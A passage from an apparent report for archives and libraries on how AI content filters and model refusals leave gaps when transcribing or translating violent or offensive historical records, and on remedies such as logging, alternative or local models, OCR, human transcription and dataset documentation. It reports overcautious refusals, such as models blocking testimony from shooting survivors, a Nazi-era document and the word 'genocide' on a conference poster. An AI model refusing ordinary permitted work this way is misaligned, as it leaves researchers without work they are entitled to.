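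The log recovers no text by itself, but the other remedies depend on it.

Softened wording doesn't show up in a log, so a library also has to compare some of the model's transcriptions with hand-checked ones. The check doesn't have to be large. If a model changes 3% of offensive words, checking 100 of those words would miss the problem only about one time in twenty.

### Retries, settings and other hosted models

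Resending a blocked passage is easy but recovers little text. In Tekgürler's tests of Gemini, a second attempt filled only a small share of the gaps, while turning off the adjustable filters filled almost all of them. Two or three attempts are enough to overcome network faults and most intermittent blocks. Further attempts could look like an effort to get round the filter, and the provider may suspend the account.

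An archive can therefore choose the least restrictive documented setting its provider allows, and apply for a modified filter where the provider requires approval. This won't remove every block. *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, describes a user's attempt to translate a dataset into Filipino with all the adjustable filters set to BLOCK_NONE. Some requests still failed with the codes PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST, the second of which refers to forbidden terms. The user's example begins with the words "Lesson Plan". This is one person's report, so it can't show how common such blocks are.

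Some protections should stay in place. If testimony about the sexual abuse of a child triggers one, the archive shouldn't reword or disguise the passage to get it past the filter. Staff can transcribe it themselves under the archive's access rules, after checking the law.

Another company's model can fill some of the other gaps. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found little overlap in what different models refused. Even two models from the same company differed, with GPT-4.1 refusing 4.9% of requests on topics that are politically sensitive in China and GPT-5 only 0.4%. In the chat-window study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed all the judging tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash had blocked, according to Lantern's summary.

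The second model may be as good as the first. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 9.74 on Tekgürler's translation measure, slightly above Gemini 1.5, although such scores can hide missing sentences. But the second model would handle mostly violent or sexual passages. If it modernises spelling and the first model doesn't, a historian might think that crime reporters spelled differently from other journalists. Running the second model on a random sample of ordinary passages as well would reveal such differences.

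### Running a model locally

A library that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the provider's filter, and it can keep the model file and repeat the work years later. This can also be cheap on a large scale. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* describes how the Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard Law School Library and the Boston Public Library processed 1,473,635 scans of newspapers from 1795 to 1930. They used dots.mocr, an open-weight model with only three billion parameters, alongside Tesseract, a conventional OCR program.

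The team owned its hardware, but estimated that renting the same machines would have cost about $25,000, or less than two cents a scan. Generating the text with the most advanced commercial models would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000. This comparison slightly overstates the local system's savings, because cheaper hosted models exist and the $25,000 leaves out staff time. For example, the team had to mark 47,485 boxes on 1,020 pages to train the software that finds articles, though a library with similar newspapers can reuse the result.

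Local models have other faults. Dots.mocr sometimes invents text or repeats the same word endlessly, so the team removed the repetitions afterwards. Its predecessor, dots.ocr, correctly supplied the missing letters in a damaged advertisement for storage rooms, but the same guesswork can produce a plausible but incorrect word.

A model run locally can still refuse or soften a passage. Arnett and colleagues compared three models for labelling offensive historical texts and found that Claude 3 Haiku refused most often. They chose Llama 3.1, partly because its labels matched human judgements well, and used it to label two million samples. Yet a small version of Llama 3.1 was one of the two models that refused many passages from interviews with shooting survivors. Libraries should therefore test a model on their most difficult pages and on the exact task they plan to use it for.

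Translation from a rare language may be harder to do on a local machine. Cohere's open-weight model Aya scored 5.74 on Osman Agha's memoir. A conventional Turkish translation model scored 2.83, or 3.87 after Tekgürler trained it further on novels and some Ottoman works. Newer open-weight models are probably much better, but an archive would still need someone who reads the language to check the translations.

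Privacy rules limit where some records can be processed. Oberbichler and Petz's *Evaluating bias within an epistemological framework for AI-based research in the humanities* describes a study of political trials in Austria between 1933 and 1938. The files contain sensitive personal data, so the researchers process them locally or on servers that comply with German privacy rules.

### Conventional OCR and human transcribers

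Conventional OCR doesn't filter pages by content and rarely invents whole words or sentences, so it is a sensible fallback for blocked pages of print, though it can't translate them. It is much weaker on handwriting. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of an assistant for exploring civil rights papers in South Carolina, shows one transcript by the commercial program ABBYY that garbles a handwritten document and another that omits part of a printed one.

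Filling only the blocked passages with less accurate OCR text can also distort word counts. *American Stories* (Dell, Carlson and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of American newspapers, used software that got 8.9% of characters wrong in a sample from the 1850s and 1.8% in one from the 1910s. If errors fell independently on each letter, the word "murder" would be transcribed correctly 57% of the time in the first sample and 90% in the second. Real errors cluster on bad pages, so the loss would probably be smaller. Even so, a historian who counted exact matches might find a rise in murder reports that came partly from better printing. Using the same OCR for every passage in the count would prevent the blocked ones from being less accurate than the rest, but it wouldn't remove the difference between decades.

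Human transcription solves most of these problems but costs much more. Suppose a model fails on 3% of a collection of 10,000 pages. At the rates that Dahl and colleagues reported for their medical directories, running the model on the whole collection would cost about €300, and transcribing the 300 missing pages by hand would cost €4,410. Transcribing everything by hand would cost €147,000. If the library can't afford to transcribe all the blocked pages, it can transcribe a random sample of them and use it to correct its estimates, but the blocked pages outside the sample will still be missing from searches.

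Arnett and colleagues used a language model for most of their labelling partly to spare people from reading offensive text. In an archive, the pages left for people to transcribe would include accounts of the worst assaults and massacres in the collection. Reading them can be distressing, so a library should warn transcribers, share the pages among several people and let anyone decline.

### What a dataset should document

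Someone who downloads a dataset needs to know how it was made. Bowes and Varley (2025), in *University Cultural Collections and Generative AI*, recommend that libraries and museums routinely publish their input parameters, prompts and a statement of which AI tools they used. Oberbichler and Petz offer a documentation sheet for AI models in research. If a content filter might block some of the material, the documentation also has to account for the passages that failed. The table below shows what this documentation could contain for an invented newspaper.

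| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and service | Full version name, company and API |
| Dates of processing | 2–6 November 2026 |
| Task | Transcription, one article per request, prompt attached |
| Filter settings | All adjustable filters set to block only high scores |
| Results | 50,000 articles sent, 48,900 usable |
| Failures | 700 provider blocks, 150 model refusals, 50 cut off partway, 200 technical faults or illegible |
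| Blocks by category | Harassment 420, sexual content 210, hate speech 160, dangerous content 130 (some articles had several labels) |
| Retries | Each failed article sent once more, with failures counted after the retry |
| Treatment of failures | 800 filled with conventional OCR, 250 transcribed by hand, 50 left blank and marked |
| Coverage by period | 1850–1879: 96.5%; 1880–1909: 98.7% |
| Coverage by subject | Crime reports: 81%; everything else: 99% |

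Overall coverage in this example is 97.8%, but only the last row shows that the model failed on almost a fifth of the articles relevant to a historian of crime. The coverage figures count only what the model returned, so they would stay the same after staff filled the gaps. Each article should also carry a label showing whether its text came from the model, conventional OCR or a person.

A library can easily calculate coverage by period from the dates of newspaper issues, but coverage by subject is harder to measure because nobody has read the missing articles. The library can estimate it by reading a random sample of those articles in the scans, or by searching older OCR text for keywords. Either way, it should publish its method and sample size.

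The American Stories dataset labels each piece of text as legible, borderline or illegible. About 26 million of its 438 million article regions, or 6%, are illegible, and a further 18% are borderline. Users can see how these labels vary by place and year, and can exclude newspapers with many unreadable articles. Dell and colleagues warn that legibility matters because social scientists often search for a keyword and record a zero when they don't find it. Datasets could label blocked articles in a similar way, recording each one's date, position on the page and reason for the failure, so that nobody mistakes it for an article without the keyword.

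An archive may have good reason not to publish the complete list of blocked passages, because it could lead readers to intimate testimony about people whose relatives are still alive. In that case, the archive could publish the totals and share the list with researchers on request.

### Offensive text in large collections

Dataset builders also have to decide what to do with offensive text once they have transcribed it. Dell and colleagues kept it in American Stories, arguing that filtering out antiquated or offensive terms would make the dataset useless for studying changes of meaning and historical contexts. Their argument is convincing, because researchers tracing how a word became an insult need the texts that use it as one.

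The paper also recommends against training generative models on the dataset, because much of its language doesn't fit present-day standards. But it suggests using the dataset to train a historically oriented language model. These recommendations are compatible if the model is for studying the past rather than for general use, but the paper could have made that distinction clearer.

American Stories still doesn't transcribe the roughly 221 million regions that its software identified as advertisements, because unusual fonts and layouts make them hard to read. Many notices about people who had escaped slavery are therefore probably missing, although the software mistakes some advertisements for articles and includes them. This loss would affect a historian of slavery in much the same way as a content filter would, even though it has nothing to do with offensive content.

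The Boston newspaper dataset also keeps texts in their original form. Its warning about offensive content covers the catalogue descriptions too, since cataloguers often copied offensive titles or wrote offensive descriptions themselves. The project marks each occurrence of terms from lists about race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship. These matches help researchers find relevant articles, but the team warns against using them to judge what an article is about.

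Common Corpus, by contrast, is a collection of about two trillion tokens for training language models, and its older books and newspapers make up only part of it. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) argue that training on unfiltered historical texts would lead models to reproduce harmful language. They therefore filter these texts with Celadon, a classifier that Arnett and colleagues designed for historical material.

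Celadon scores each text from 0 to 3 for prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and disability, and for violence. Arnett and colleagues then propose three treatments:

| Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep the text unchanged |
| Total of 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 and nothing else | Add a content warning written by a language model |
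| Total of 7 or more | Have a language model rewrite the text |

No category can contribute more than 3 points, so a text needs points in at least three categories before the model rewrites it. A graphic murder report without any prejudice would get only a warning, as would a column with the highest scores for both racism and violence. The thresholds are lenient because Arnett and colleagues consider overcorrecting historical texts almost as harmful as leaving too much offensive material in.

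The classifier is practical for a huge collection. It scored 100,000 texts in five minutes, while Llama 3.1 took almost three and a half hours. But it learned from Llama's labels, which the researchers had checked against human judgements of only a few extracts. On a measure that gives more weight to rare scores, it matched Llama's labels about 70% to 75% of the time.

The purpose of a collection explains most of these differences. Someone who reads a racist column in a newspaper archive can see its date and author. A model trained on the column may repeat its ideas to a user without giving its date or author, so the case for filtering is stronger. Rewriting the column would still ruin it as historical evidence. Common Corpus also uses a model to correct OCR errors, which may rewrite the text on badly damaged pages rather than correct it. A historian who needs the original wording should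 follow the source links that Common Corpus provides for most of its documents.

Even for training, an archive can reasonably leave its text unfiltered. The Boston team also wants AI developers to use its newspapers, but leaves any filtering to them. It cites earlier research in which models trained on good historical texts became better at analysing such texts. If developers removed most of the offensive material, their models might become worse at recognising old insults.

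Oberbichler and Petz worked with court files in which officials labelled defendants as morally corrupt, Socialist or Jewish. They argue that researchers should keep such labels for the analysis but reduce discriminatory language when they publish the results and data. This makes sense for a summary written for the public, but replacing the labels in a published dataset would prevent other researchers from checking the analysis. Adding neutral descriptions in a separate column would avoid this, because the original wording would stay intact.

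### Exceptions for researchers

Archives can make better use of the existing settings, but only providers can change the rules. Waddington, a historian, and de Blacquiere-Clarkson, both at the University of Leeds, argued for change in *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI 'censorship'* (2025). They describe how Gemini Advanced, a paid version of Google's chatbot, suddenly stopped while digitising a document from Nazi Germany and displayed a message that it couldn't complete the task. In another case, an AI system flagged the word "genocide" on a poster for a genocide studies conference and suggested "G Studies" instead.

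They accept that companies need some restrictions, but propose that companies publish their filtering criteria, let verified researchers override the filters, and regularly review the rules with experts. They also want the outside experts who test models for problems to include people from the humanities. OpenAI's list of the expertise it wanted for this work included many academic fields but none from the humanities.

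The anecdotes are weak evidence of how often filters interfere with research. The account of the Nazi document doesn't give a reason code, so something other than a harm filter may have stopped the answer. But Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson argue that nobody outside the companies can know the scale of the problem, which is a good reason to ask for more information.

Published criteria would help but wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's description of its moderation service distinguishes extremely graphic violence from neutral descriptions of violence in context, which OpenAI doesn't consider undesirable. But in the Wikipedia test, the service flagged a good deal of historical text as violent. Archives would learn more from error rates measured on historical texts, separately for each language and period. Companies could publish these rates without making an exception for anyone.

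Providers have reasons to be cautious about exceptions. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an article about its public rules for model behaviour, that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, intentions or plans for an answer. The model also can't see what safeguards exist elsewhere or check whether a user who says "I am a historian" is telling the truth. OpenAI also keeps a small set of rules that neither users nor developers can override, mainly to prevent catastrophic harm, physical injury and illegal activity.

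Verification would partly solve this problem. A company can confirm that a customer is a national archive, sign a contract with it and limit access to named staff. Microsoft already runs a similar approval process for modified filters. But a company can't easily check the purpose of every request, and someone could steal an approved account or use it for other work. Verification could also favour large institutions in rich countries over independent historians and small community archives, unless companies accepted recommendations from libraries or scholarly societies.

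An exception for particular tasks would reach more people. Tekgürler argues that translation isn't the same as chat, and that a missing sentence could be the one a victim of war most needed others to read. The same problem could affect courts and aid organisations that translate testimony today. But people could abuse an exception for text they supply, for example by asking a model to translate dangerous instructions from another language. Companies could start by exempting transcription of printed pages, where the risk is smallest.

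OpenAI's rules already include an exception of this kind. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version allows a model to transform restricted content that the user supplies, including dangerous information and sensitive personal data. Under those rules, the model could translate a wartime weapons manual for a museum. The exception does not cover sexual content involving minors, which the model may not transform even if the user supplies the text. OpenAI keeps revising the rules, so an archive should check the current version.

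A translation isn't guaranteed even when the rules permit it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the rules fully, and the rules cover only the model, so a separate safety filter could still block the manual. But a published rule gives the museum grounds for a complaint because, as OpenAI notes, a public standard helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or intentional.

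Google's and Anthropic's positions are less clear. Google demonstrates translation in its example code, but when Tekgürler wrote in 2025, it hadn't explained how its safety settings should apply to translation. Google has since turned off the adjustable filters by default, which removes much of the practical problem, but the fixed protections remain. Before starting a large job with Claude, an archive should ask Anthropic how its usage policy applies to transcribing and translating violent records, and keep the answer with the project's documentation.

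Companies could make some improvements without trusting anyone's stated purpose. They could identify the paragraph that caused a block, use separate codes for harm, copying and technical faults, and announce filter changes in advance. Very precise explanations would also help people looking for ways round a filter, so a company might reasonably name the paragraph and the category but not the exact words. That would usually be enough for an archive to find the passage on the scan and give it to a transcriber.
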